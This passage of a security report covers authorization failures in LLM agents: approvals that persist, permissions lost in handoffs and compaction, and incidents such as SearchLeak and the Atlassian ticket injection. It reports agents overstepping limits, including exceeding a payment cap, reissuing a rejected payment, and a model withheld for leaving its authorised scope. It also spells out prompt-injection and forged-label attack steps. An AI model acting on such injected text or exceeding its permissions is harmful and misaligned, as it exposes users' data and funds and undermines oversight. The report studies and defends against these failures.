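A permission can also cause trouble because nobody withdraws it. Many agents offer to remember a user's approval. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight coding agents store these approvals and finds that some store much less detail than the user saw when approving. When a user of Google's Gemini CLI permanently approves a command that changes the access settings of one note, the program stores only the command's name, "chmod". It will then run chmod on any other file without asking. Goose stores only the name of the tool. OpenAI's Codex stores the beginning of the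 command but not the project, so an approval given in one project also works in another.

These approvals accumulate across tasks. The researchers measured what share of later actions that would normally need approval could go ahead without it. In Goose, approvals from one earlier task covered all of them. In Gemini CLI, approvals covered 12% after one task and 84% after 64. In Codex and OpenCode, which match commands more closely, they covered only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

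To see whether this helps attackers, they ran 508 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo on six models. Before each attack, the agent had a history of up to 64 harmless tasks, and it kept the approvals from them. The researchers fixed these histories without checking whether they would help the attack. They broke the success rate into three parts:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(no approval needed, given an attempt) × P(success, given that it ran)

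For GPT-4.1 with 64 earlier tasks, this is

0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 ≈ 0.279

With no earlier tasks, the model was about as easy to fool (the first factor was 0.368), but the second factor was zero, so no attack succeeded. When there were earlier tasks, the approvals left over from them removed the permission question that would otherwise have stopped the model.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest increase, at 35.1 percentage points. The next table shows how the success rate after 64 tasks depended on what a stored approval covered.

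| Model | Any use of the same tool | Same tool and wider group, such as an email domain | Same tool and exact target | Current task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

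Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in only about one case in 500, so its stored approvals hardly mattered. The zeros in the last column follow from the set-up, since every attack needed an action outside the current task. Limiting approvals to one task also makes users answer the same questions again in the next one.

The figures are based on the assumption that a request for approval always stops the attack. Users accept most such requests, so remembering approvals probably does less harm than the figures indicate.

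Even an approval for one exact command can be too broad if the command's effect changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 55 cases from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. In each case, the attack left the command unchanged but altered something it relied on, such as the program it started or a library that program loaded. Stored approvals raised the success rate of these attacks by 24.9 percentage points on average. Goose, which had the broadest approvals, was the most exposed. Codex matches commands to approvals more closely, but this gave only limited protection when someone replaced the contents of an approved script.

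The average isn't an estimate of everyday risk, because the researchers chose cases in which the changed surroundings were known to affect the command and earlier tasks that would produce the necessary approval. They recommend that an agent store the circumstances behind an approval and ask again if those change. The bank's permission to run the monthly reporting script should therefore lapse when someone edits the script.

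### Permissions lost between agents

When one agent passes work to another, the second may never receive the limits that applied to the first. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated companies. An employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can't open the relevant record, so it asks a human resources, finance or security agent that can read the whole record, then passes the answer on to the employee.

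Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs (78%) across ten models. In one finance run, an employee named Alex asked about a project's budget for the next quarter. He was entitled to see six fields of the record, including the project's owner and its public budget status. The specialist added four more, including a supplier's sealed bid of $2,437,910.

The specialist could ask who had made the request and what that person was allowed to see. Agents asked questions in only six runs, always after opening the record. They asked only about the work itself, such as which financial year applied, and never about the employee's permissions. The assistants also failed to stop most disclosures, passing on 70 of the specialists' 73.

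The models protected some information even without being told whose request it was. No answer revealed anyone's pay, but 21 of the 30 human resources answers revealed a performance rating, so a model's judgment about what is private cannot replace the company's rules.

Ma and colleagues deliberately chose a weak set-up. The request reached the specialist without the employee's identity, the specialist was told to trust the agent that asked and answer fully, and the record tool returned every field. The 78% therefore applies to systems that don't pass permissions along with the request, and a better-designed system should do much better.

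### Passing on identity and checking inside the tool

One remedy is to send the employee's identity and permitted fields with the request. In the repaired version, software outside the models fills in these details from the login session and the company's policy. If a request to a specialist lacks them, the software rejects it. The specialist is instructed to reveal only the listed fields. In 20 new runs, the employee received no restricted information and always got an answer that at least mentioned the topic.

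With 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%. The new runs also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the ten models in the original test, so the model may account for part of the improvement. In one run, the assistant left out the required fields three times, and the software rejected each request. The assistant then answered from the public directory, which was safe but less helpful.

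After this repair, the specialist can still read the whole record, so the other fields stay private only if it follows a stated permission. The record tool can instead check permissions itself and remove forbidden fields before any model reads them. EAIR's version of this check uses a trusted identity sent with the request to determine whose permissions to apply, and the tool can then return just the permitted fields. If that identity is missing, the tool refuses the whole request, including the parts the employee could have seen.

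The two measures therefore work best together, and the token exchange described earlier would give the bank a way to pass on the identity.

A limit that several agents share also belongs in a check inside the tool. In another EAIR test, five customer-service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 without further approval, under a company limit of $40 per customer each quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents exceeded the company limit through payments that were each small enough to be allowed. In about two-thirds of those runs, the agent that broke the limit already had the total of earlier payments in its prompt.

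Ma and colleagues then made the payment tool add up all earlier payments and refuse any new payment that would push the total over the limit. None of 20 new runs went over it. But in some of them, the finance agent rejected a payment and another agent then issued it under its own authority.

### Approvals that nobody gave

Handoffs can also create a permission. In a third test, a finance manager said in a meeting that he was personally inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer. Only a pricing committee could approve the discount, and nobody had asked it to. Six agents then turned the discussion into summaries, customer records, forecasts and an email.

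In 38 of 150 runs, the email that reached the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The error often started in the customer database, whose status field had only four options, none of which meant that one manager liked the idea. When the database and a summary disagreed, the next agent chose the version closer to an approval in 41 of 50 cases and never pointed out the conflict.

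Adding more fields to the database didn't help. The false statement reached the customer in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields and 9 of 30 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents took a completed form as a sign that the review had been done.

In 60 of the 96 runs with a distorted status, the agents caught the error before it reached the customer. Telling the last agent to check for unfinished approvals still left three failures in 20 runs. In some of these, an outdated summary had overwritten a later, genuine approval. Ma and colleagues conclude that each email and record needs checking against a single, versioned record of the decision. At the bank, compliance's signed approvals could serve as that record.

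## What a check that reads only text can and cannot know

An agent working alone also hands work over to itself, through a process called compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation nears the limit, the agent's software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. If the analyst works with the assistant all afternoon, by four o'clock the assistant may have only a summary of what she asked for at two.

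*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that OpenAI's Codex uses for memory compaction. The model has to write a handoff summary for another model, covering progress and decisions, constraints and user preferences, remaining steps, and critical data. The instruction doesn't require the summary to identify who supplied each piece of information.

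### Permissions that compaction drops or invents

A summary of a conversation can leave out a rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emails outside the company, then other work, and then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule when the prompt contained the full conversation. After one compaction into a summary, they broke rules in 30% of runs. The summaries had a tight word limit, so longer ones would probably leave out fewer rules.

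In a smaller test, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message and by 45 when it was in the agent's memory. It had no effect when the rule was in a system message that the software kept unchanged. The bank's email policy is therefore safest in a message that compaction doesn't alter.

For other rules, Chen proposes pinning, in which software reinserts the rule's exact text after each compaction. This reduced violations to zero in the main tests and added about 47 tokens. However, violations rose to 17% when a forged message, presented as coming from the system's operator, claimed to replace the pinned rule. Adding a statement that conversation text can't override the rule only reduced this to 10%, since the model still had only text to judge by.

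A summary can also contain a permission that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open models with no attacker involved. False approvals appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, and invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4% respectively. Replacing the false approvals with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 reruns, but only from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

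Updating a permission record repeatedly is riskier than writing it once from the full history. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had seven models keep structured records of permissions that changed over time, and two other models act on those records. The acting models carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the record was written once from the full history, and 27.7% when the previous record was updated after each new block of history. The researchers chose difficult cases, so these aren't everyday rates, but the comparison favours rebuilding a permission record from the full history.

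### How a summary takes the user's place

A check outside the model should catch an agent that acts on a false summary. But Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that the summary can change what the check permits. They studied Progent, which uses a model to write a policy from the user's request and ordinary software to enforce it. Progent looks for the request in the latest user message. In their example, the failure happens in four steps:

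1. A user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. Progent's policy permits no payments.
2. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. The agent tries to do so, and Progent refuses.
3. The software compacts the conversation. The summary lists the refused transfer as unfinished work, with the attacker's account number, and the software inserts it as a user message.
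4. The user asks the agent to continue. Progent writes a new policy from the text in the user's place, and the new policy permits a transfer to the attacker.

The summary accurately recorded what had happened, the policy matched the text it came from, and the software enforced the policy. The error was treating the summary as the user's own words.

Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and in all of them the software inserted the summary as a user message. These recordings do not measure how often an attack would succeed in either product, because the researchers ran Progent separately.

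Progent normally writes one policy per session, which a later summary can't change. The researchers had it write a new policy for each request instead. With a fixed policy, the agent finished a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when the policy was renewed. The change is reasonable, but the failure affects only checks that renew their policies from the conversation.

To separate the effect of the summary's position from that of its contents, they varied the text in the user's place:

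| Text in the user's place | New policy permits more than the old one | New policy includes the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| A request to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, repeated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Summary without the injected text | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Full summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| A request to continue, with the full summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

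The same summary had no effect as a tool result, but as a user message it widened most policies, and the injected text then added the attacker's account to many of them.

Some software loses the record of who said what even earlier. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined coding agents that turn the conversation into one string before summarising it, with labels such as "[User]:" as ordinary text. An attacker can imitate a user message by putting the same label in a web page. In five such agents, 87% to 100% of summaries recorded a forged approval as the user's own. Four agents that kept each message's role in a separate field never made this mistake in 15 runs each.

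Separate role fields stop forged labels, but they don't help if the finished summary then goes into a user message. Codex and Gemini CLI were among the four agents that resisted the forged label. When Fei and colleagues used those products' summary prompts with a small 2024 model, the attacker's account still reached the policy in 6 of 40 banking runs with Codex's prompt and 3 of 40 with Gemini CLI's.

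### When the summary drops the account

If the summary omits the attacker's account number, the policy can include it only by chance. Fei and colleagues prove a retention bound, which limits this chance to

ℓ² / 2ʰ

where ℓ is the policy's maximum length in characters and *h* is the unpredictability of the number in bits. For a random 16-digit number and a 2,000-character policy, the limit is 2,000² / 10¹⁶, or four in ten billion. In the experiments, 918 summaries dropped the attacker's identifier, and none of the resulting policies included it.

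A policy written from a summary that omits the attacker's account number can still allow a transfer to that account, because the policy may permit a payment without restricting the recipient. Of 410 such banking policies, 78 allowed the attacker's transfer.

### The text-only bound

If the summary keeps an account number, the check has to determine whether the number came from a legitimate source or an attacker. Fei and colleagues call a check text-only if the text itself is the only evidence in its input of who wrote what. They compare a case in which a legitimate source wrote a particular record with one in which an attacker wrote it.

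Let *P*ᴸ be the probability distribution of everything the check reads in the legitimate case, and *P*ᴬ the distribution in the attacker's case. Let *p*ᴸ and *p*ᴬ be the probabilities that the check permits an action using the value in the record, such as a payment to the account it gives. Then

*p*ᴸ − *p*ᴬ ≤ TV(*P*ᴸ, *P*ᴬ)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

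Suppose a check decides whether to permit payments to the accounts named in rent notices. 90% of genuine notices and 60% of forged ones use plain wording, the rest demand urgent payment, and the texts don't differ in any other way. The distance between genuine and forged texts is then 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A check that accepts only plainly worded notices admits 90% of the genuine ones and 60% of the forged ones. No text-only check can make the difference between those rates larger than 0.3, so any that admits 90% of genuine notices must admit at least 60% of forged ones. If attackers start using plain wording as often as landlords do, the distance falls to zero and the check admits both kinds equally often.

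The proof is short. For each text *t*, the check permits the action with some probability *g*(*t*), which depends only on the text. The difference between the two rates is therefore

*p*ᴸ − *p*ᴬ = Σ *g*(*t*) × (*P*ᴸ(*t*) − *P*ᴬ(*t*))

where the sum covers all possible texts. It is largest when *g*(*t*) is 1 for every text that is more likely in the legitimate case and 0 for all others. With that choice, the sum equals the total variation distance, so no check can exceed the bound, and an ideal one reaches it. Building the ideal check would require knowing both distributions, which the bank doesn't.

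A better model or summary prompt can bring a check closer to the bound but can't raise the bound. Text checks can still be useful because many forgeries are clumsy and leave a large distance between forged and genuine text. The bound matters most against an attacker who has seen genuine records and can copy them.

### Why instructions stand out and false data doesn't

An instruction telling an assistant to make a payment doesn't belong in a genuine bank transaction, so an injected instruction is easy to distinguish from ordinary records. But a false account number looks just like a real one, because its digits don't show who owns the account.

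The measurements fit this explanation. When GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 summarised conversations with injected instructions, they flagged the attacker's identifier as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. Another test replaced the instruction with a notice that gave an account number as plain data, in tasks where the user had asked the agent to act on the notice. The models flagged only 3 of 32 accounts, and 18 of the 32 resulting policies included the attacker's account. With injected instructions in banking tasks, only 1 of 79 policies included it.

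The warnings matter because they are part of the input to the model that writes the policy. With the summary prompts that products ship, policies included the attacker's identifier in 7 of 230 cases where the summary contained a warning word, and in 349 of 536 where it didn't. Adding one warning sentence to otherwise identical summaries reduced the rate from 61% to 39%, so the warning itself has a limited effect.

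The software itself gives the summary the wrong role, so this failure can occur without role confusion, in which a model misjudges who is speaking because of the text's style.

### When the user has already named the payee

A check should do better if the user has already given the correct bank account, because it can then compare that account with the one in the notice. Fei and colleagues tested this in conversations with two requests. The user first gives the landlord's account and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account as plain data. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

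GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, and two models wrote policies from them. The table shows how many policies permitted a payment to the attacker's account.

| Model that wrote the policy | From the summary | From the user's own messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | None |

The summary listed the correct account alongside the one from the notice, and the policies often permitted payment to both. When GPT-5.5 wrote the policy from the user's own messages, the policy permitted the payment to the correct account every time.

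Even when a policy permits a payment, the agent has to attempt it. GPT-5.4-mini, acting as the agent, paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs under policies written from the summary. Under policies written from the user's messages, it tried to pay the attacker 34 times, and the check blocked every attempt.

Results from live tests were more mixed. In 20 Claude Code sessions with an injected instruction, 19 summaries kept the attacker's account, but they said the agent had declined the instruction, and the policies left the account out. When a notice contained only the words "Rent account:" and a number, 4 of 5 sessions led to a policy that permitted payments to the attacker. Five sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the failure can still occur after a real product's compaction.

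### Giving the check only the user's words

Software often still has the user's real messages and could compare the summary with them. Dabirsiaghi tested a check that looks for statements attributed to the user that resemble untrusted text more than anything the user wrote. It caught 77% of the forged approvals and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content, so it is a useful but incomplete improvement for existing agents.

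Fei and colleagues instead keep the summary away from the check altogether. The agent still reads it, but the model that writes the policy receives only the user's messages. Their aim is request integrity, which means that the policy writer gets every user message, unchanged and in order, or gets nothing. Their gate enforces this as follows:

1. When a user message arrives, software numbers it and attaches a message authentication code, a short tag that only a program with the secret key can produce.
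2. At compaction, a trusted program copies the tagged messages unchanged and adds another tag that covers the whole ordered list.
3. Before the next policy is written by the model, the gate verifies the tags and compares the number of messages with its own count.
4. If anything is wrong or missing, the gate installs an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

The message tags expose a forged request, and the list tag prevents an attacker from repeating an old one. The count reveals a missing message, such as one from the analyst telling the assistant not to send the summary after all. An attacker who tampers with the records can stop the agent from working but can't add a permission.

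The researchers tested the gate in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

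No attack succeeded while the agent read the summary and the gate supplied the policy. The one attack that succeeded with the gate had also worked without compaction. Zero successes in 40 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so the proof is better evidence for the gate than the benchmark is. In a separate test, the researchers tried eight ways of tampering with the message records, over 608 trials in all. In every trial, the gate released either exactly the user's messages or nothing.

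Verification took 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request. The gate also needs two secret keys, a few counters and a 32-byte tag for each user message and compaction. This overhead is small, but a company has to build the gate into its agent software, and the tests used replayed benchmark sessions instead of a product.

OpenAI uses a simpler method in Guardian, the part of Codex that reviews an agent's actions against what the user authorised. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle, and it gave the policy writer the same text as the gate in all 40 runs. But when the messages passed through a file that the agent could edit, their filter accepted messages that an attacker had replayed or spliced in, while the gate refused them. The bank doesn't need the tags if it keeps the analyst's messages in a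 store that the agent can't change.

### Assumptions and limits of the proofs

The guarantee depends on the software labelling each message correctly when it arrives. It also depends on the agent having no access to the keys and counters, which is hard to prevent if the agent can run code on the same machine. Anything the user pastes into a message, including hidden text, counts as the user's own words.

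The text-only bound still applies to any detail the user leaves to a document. If a user asks the agent to pay the account on an invoice, the gate proves that the user made the request, but not who wrote the invoice. To check the account, the bank could look it up in its own supplier records or require a signature from the supplier.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, reaches a similar conclusion about notes that agents save for later sessions. In the paper's formal model, checks based on a note's content or recorded sources fail once the agent rewrites untrusted text as its own note. The software therefore has to record the information's origin when it saves the note and carry that record over to anything derived from it. A program checked every reachable state for a memory with three slots and at most two sessions, but the extension to larger systems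 relies partly on an argument worked out by hand.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a broader claim about models themselves. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from the model's internal representations is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is now the distance between the two sets of representations. With a distance of 0.3, the best guess would be wrong 35% of the time. They conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection against prompt injection.

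Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the representations that matter most, those the model computes from the whole prompt. Small networks can learn to follow genuine role markers without being misled by imitations, so the overlap may not be inevitable while the markers are present. Their theorem also excludes systems in which an outside policy engine makes the decision, so it isn't evidence against enforced permissions.

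Request integrity covers what the user asked for, but not whether she is allowed to have it. If the analyst requested the email at ten and lost access to the client at eleven, the gate would still deliver her request at noon, complete and unaltered. To refuse it, the mail service would need commit-time authorization, which checks her permission at the moment of sending.

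## What has gone wrong in deployed products

Most of the failures described so far happened in tests. Deployed products have also failed, and in some cases the vendor has published a cause and a fix.

### Approvals that covered something else

Agents that run commands on a user's computer usually ask for approval first. Santos-Grueiro reviewed published security advisories for three such products and found seventeen cases, all since fixed, in which the program did something its permission didn't cover. Thirteen were in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, two in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and two in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

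In twelve of the cases, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval had never covered the action. In one of them, Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server showed the command that would start the server but left out its arguments, the extra words that can change what a command does. Even a user who read the whole dialog therefore approved only part of what would run. The dialog has shown the arguments since version 1.3.

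In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, if someone rewrote a script after an OpenClaw user approved it but before it ran, OpenClaw ran the new contents under the old approval. Since version 2026.3.8, OpenClaw has compared the script with a snapshot taken at approval and refused to run it if it has changed.

In six of the twelve cases, including the Cursor dialog, the product ran a command or arguments that the user hadn't approved. In another five, it applied a permission meant for one folder, machine or environment to a different one. In the last, Claude Code could install the newest version of a plugin when the user had approved a specific older one. Vendors classified none of these twelve as time-of-check to time-of-use faults, though they did classify four of the five cases where something changed between the approval and the action that way. A security team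 that looks only for such changes would therefore miss most of these problems.

Each fix checks a single fact, usually when the command runs. Between versions 2026.2.14 and 2026.8.1, OpenClaw released separate fixes for the arguments, the program inside a wrapper command, the folder and the machine. Recording the whole action in the approval from the start would probably have made many of them unnecessary. By Santos-Grueiro's count, 14 of the 17 fixes check something that commit-time authorization always requires. The other three check an outside fact that the policy has to name, such as the contents of a script.

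None of the fixes involves changing a model. In 2024, Jenkins, a tool that automates software builds, had a similar fault that let users rerun a script after an administrator had revoked its approval.

Products still differ in what an approval covers. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, ties each approval to one tool call and a fingerprint of its arguments. Claude Code's documentation describes checking where a file path leads a second time, when the program opens the file. OpenAI's documentation for Codex doesn't state what a one-time approval is tied to. A bank considering one of these products could test it by approving a script, editing it before it runs and seeing whether the agent asks for approval again.

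### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

On 21 January 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot was found to be summarising emails that companies had correctly configured it not to use. According to the alert quoted by Windows Central, the emails had a sensitivity label and the company had configured a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which should have kept Copilot from using their contents. Copilot Chat still used emails in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder.

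Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from those two folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the fix began in early February and that the inbox seemed to be protected, although threads in the Sent folder can include incoming messages. A confidential email from a client could therefore have reached Copilot through the analyst's reply to it.

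A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that the company had deployed a configuration update to customers worldwide. The spokesperson added that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This can be true even though the control failed, because two separate checks apply to the same email:

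| Check | Question | Correct answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | May the analyst read an email she wrote? | Yes | She could read it |
| DLP rule | May Copilot use its contents? | No | Copilot used them |

The first check worked. The second exists because a company may want to keep some text away from an AI system even when the user is allowed to read it. The analyst might paste a summary into a message to a colleague, forgetting that part of it came from a confidential email. The bank might also have assured a client or a regulator that no AI system processes certain correspondence, and the fault would have made that assurance false even if only authorised people read the text.

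Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". Nobody had changed the settings, but the software didn't apply them, so they gave no protection. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* noted at the time that a full incident report was still to come, and that the bug might have existed from the start or come from a recent change. A bank would need to know which it was to work out how long its emails were exposed.

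### Asana's connector and other companies' data

Asana, which makes project-planning software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could connect AI assistants to their projects. On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could have let users at one company reach other companies' data. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), that data included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers.

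SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access control. The server limited users to the types of data they were allowed to see but didn't properly separate customers, so a user could also see other customers' data of those types. Asana's notice to customers, quoted by UpGuard (2025), described the cause only as a bug in its code, and Asana promised a formal post-mortem on request.

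Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and had it running again on 17 June. Customers had to reconnect manually. Asana also offered them logs and asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else. UpGuard reports that the bug seems to have been in the first release, so the exposure could have lasted the 34 days from release to discovery.

Asana didn't notify customers of the bug until 16 June. The copy of its status page in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) describes the outage as "maintenance" until that day, so a company that relied on the page had no reason to check its logs for the first eleven days.

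If the bank used a connector like this, its own access rules would have offered little protection. The bank controls which of its employees may use the connector, but only the vendor's software can keep another customer's assistant away from the bank's data. The bank also can't easily test from its own account whether the vendor's software does this.

### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as password resets. Its AI agents should act only for a user who has logged in. The security firm AppOmni said that an attacker with no login could impersonate an employee by using that person's email address (Knowles, 2026, *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*). The attacker could then trigger agent actions as that employee, who might be an administrator.

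AppOmni reported the flaw in October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, according to its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. Companies that run the software themselves received an update to install. The public record, GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but SC Media reported that nobody had observed an attack using it.

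This resembles the forged staff number in a request header. An email address identifies an employee but doesn't prove that the employee sent the request, since colleagues, clients and often strangers know it too. Once the platform had accepted the false identity, every later permission check could work correctly and still let the attacker through, because the administrator was entitled to perform the action.

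The result was also close to a confused deputy, except that the powers belonged to the employee the attacker was impersonating, not the agent's own account. Giving the agent a narrower account would therefore not have been enough, because the platform had to verify who was making the request.

### A support ticket with an employee's powers

An attacker doesn't have to impersonate an employee if a real one will pass on the attacker's text. Researchers at Cato, a network security company, demonstrated this with the MCP server of Atlassian, whose products many companies use for support tickets. Willison (2025) summarises the attack:

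1. Someone outside the company submits a support ticket that contains hidden instructions.
2. An employee uses an AI assistant, connected through the MCP server, to deal with the ticket.
3. The assistant follows the instructions with the employee's permissions.
4. It copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it, or changes something inside the company.

This was a demonstration, not an incident. The ticket was real, and the employee had logged in properly and was entitled to use the internal data. The problem is much harder to fix than Asana's bug because no access check was missing.

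In a general note to customers, Atlassian calls using MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action" and lists precautions that may reduce the risk, which leaves much of the responsibility with the customer. The label checks described earlier would help at the bank.

### A Copilot leak through a link

In June 2026, the security company Varonis described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called SearchLeak. Copilot should show search results only to the user who ran the search. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), one click on a crafted link could send emails, calendar details and files to an attacker instead. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to catch it.

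The attack combined three weaknesses. The first, which Varonis calls "Parameter-to-Prompt", was specific to AI, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. Text in the link became part of Copilot's prompt, although the user had typed nothing. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the whole attack as a combination of prompt injection and web security flaws.

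Microsoft released its advisory on SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. It lists the cause as command injection, an old type of software flaw in which a program runs part of its input as a command. Microsoft fixed the problem before Varonis published the details on 15 June. On 7 May, Microsoft had released an advisory with the same title for a separate flaw, so companies need to track these flaws by CVE number.

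*Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* (McCann, 2026) reports that the attack could reach anything the targeted user could open, including two-factor authentication codes and meeting notes. Checking the user's permissions would not have stopped it, because Copilot was searching on behalf of someone who was allowed to see the results, and the failure was in where the data went afterwards.

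SearchLeak also makes CW1226324 look more serious. An attacker who takes control of Copilot's search can steal only what Copilot will read, so a working DLP rule should limit the damage. While that rule was failing, a similar attack might have reached labelled emails that a company thought Copilot couldn't read. There is no evidence that anyone combined the two, and Microsoft had begun fixing CW1226324 months before Varonis described SearchLeak.

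### A model that didn't stay within its scope

All of these cases involved faulty software or false or hostile input from an attacker. A model might also exceed its permissions without either. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

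OpenAI made this decision before the release, so it isn't an example of a deployed product failing. It is still important evidence, because a company had a strong commercial reason to release the model and decided not to. But "did not reliably stay within its authorised scope" could describe several different problems:

- The model ignored a limit written in its prompt. The bank could deal with this by enforcing the limit in software.
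- The model used a valid credential for something outside the task. Narrower and shorter-lived tokens would help.
- The model found a way around a check that should have stopped it. This would be the most worrying for the bank, because it would cast doubt on the enforcement itself.

To judge the risk, a bank would need to know which of these happened, how often, what instructions the model had and which software checks were active. Without those details, the decision shows that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to delay a product, but the bank can't use it to estimate a failure rate for that model or any other.

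### Sorting the cases by cause

The last column in the table is a judgment about whether a model that followed every legitimate instruction, and no others, would have prevented the problem.

| Case | Main cause | Would an obedient model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve approvals that never covered the action | Software fault | No |
| Five approvals that outlived a change | Stale permission | No |
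| Labelled emails in Copilot | Software fault | No |
| Asana's connector | Software fault | No |
| ServiceNow's agents | Forged input (a false identity) | No |
| Atlassian demonstration | Forged input (text in a ticket) | Yes |
| SearchLeak | Forged input (text in a link) and software faults | Possibly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, before release | Model disobedience | Yes |

SearchLeak is an uncertain case because the model may have received text from the link as if it were the user's own question. If so, even a model that followed instructions perfectly could reasonably have answered it.

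Ordinary software faults account for most of the cases. A bank could buy the most obedient model available and still lose data through a connector that mixes up its customers. However, the table can't show that disobedience by models is rare, because it is much less likely than a software fault to produce a public report. A security advisory normally describes a flaw that a vendor can fix in a particular version. If a model includes a confidential figure in one email, there may be no such fix, and the bank may never notice.

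Santos-Grueiro's selection rules have the same effect, because they require a named fixed version and exclude forged approvals and actions taken without approval. In the experiments on revoked approvals, models often finished a task after losing permission, so models could well act without permission more often in practice than these reports suggest.

### Why incident reports don't give failure rates

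Incident reports alone don't establish a failure rate, because they include only some of the failures and usually omit the number of opportunities to fail.

The number of published faults depends on how many exist and on how many of them somebody finds and publishes. If a product has *f* faults and the share that becomes public is *d*, then the expected number of reports is

*r* = *f* × *d*

OpenClaw has 13 of the 17 advisories and Claude Code has two. If, for illustration, half of OpenClaw's faults of this kind had become public but only a tenth of Claude Code's, OpenClaw would have 26 faults and Claude Code 20. If the same share had become public for both, OpenClaw would have six and a half times as many. Nobody outside the companies knows the real shares, and a product that invites researchers to look for flaws will look worse by this count.

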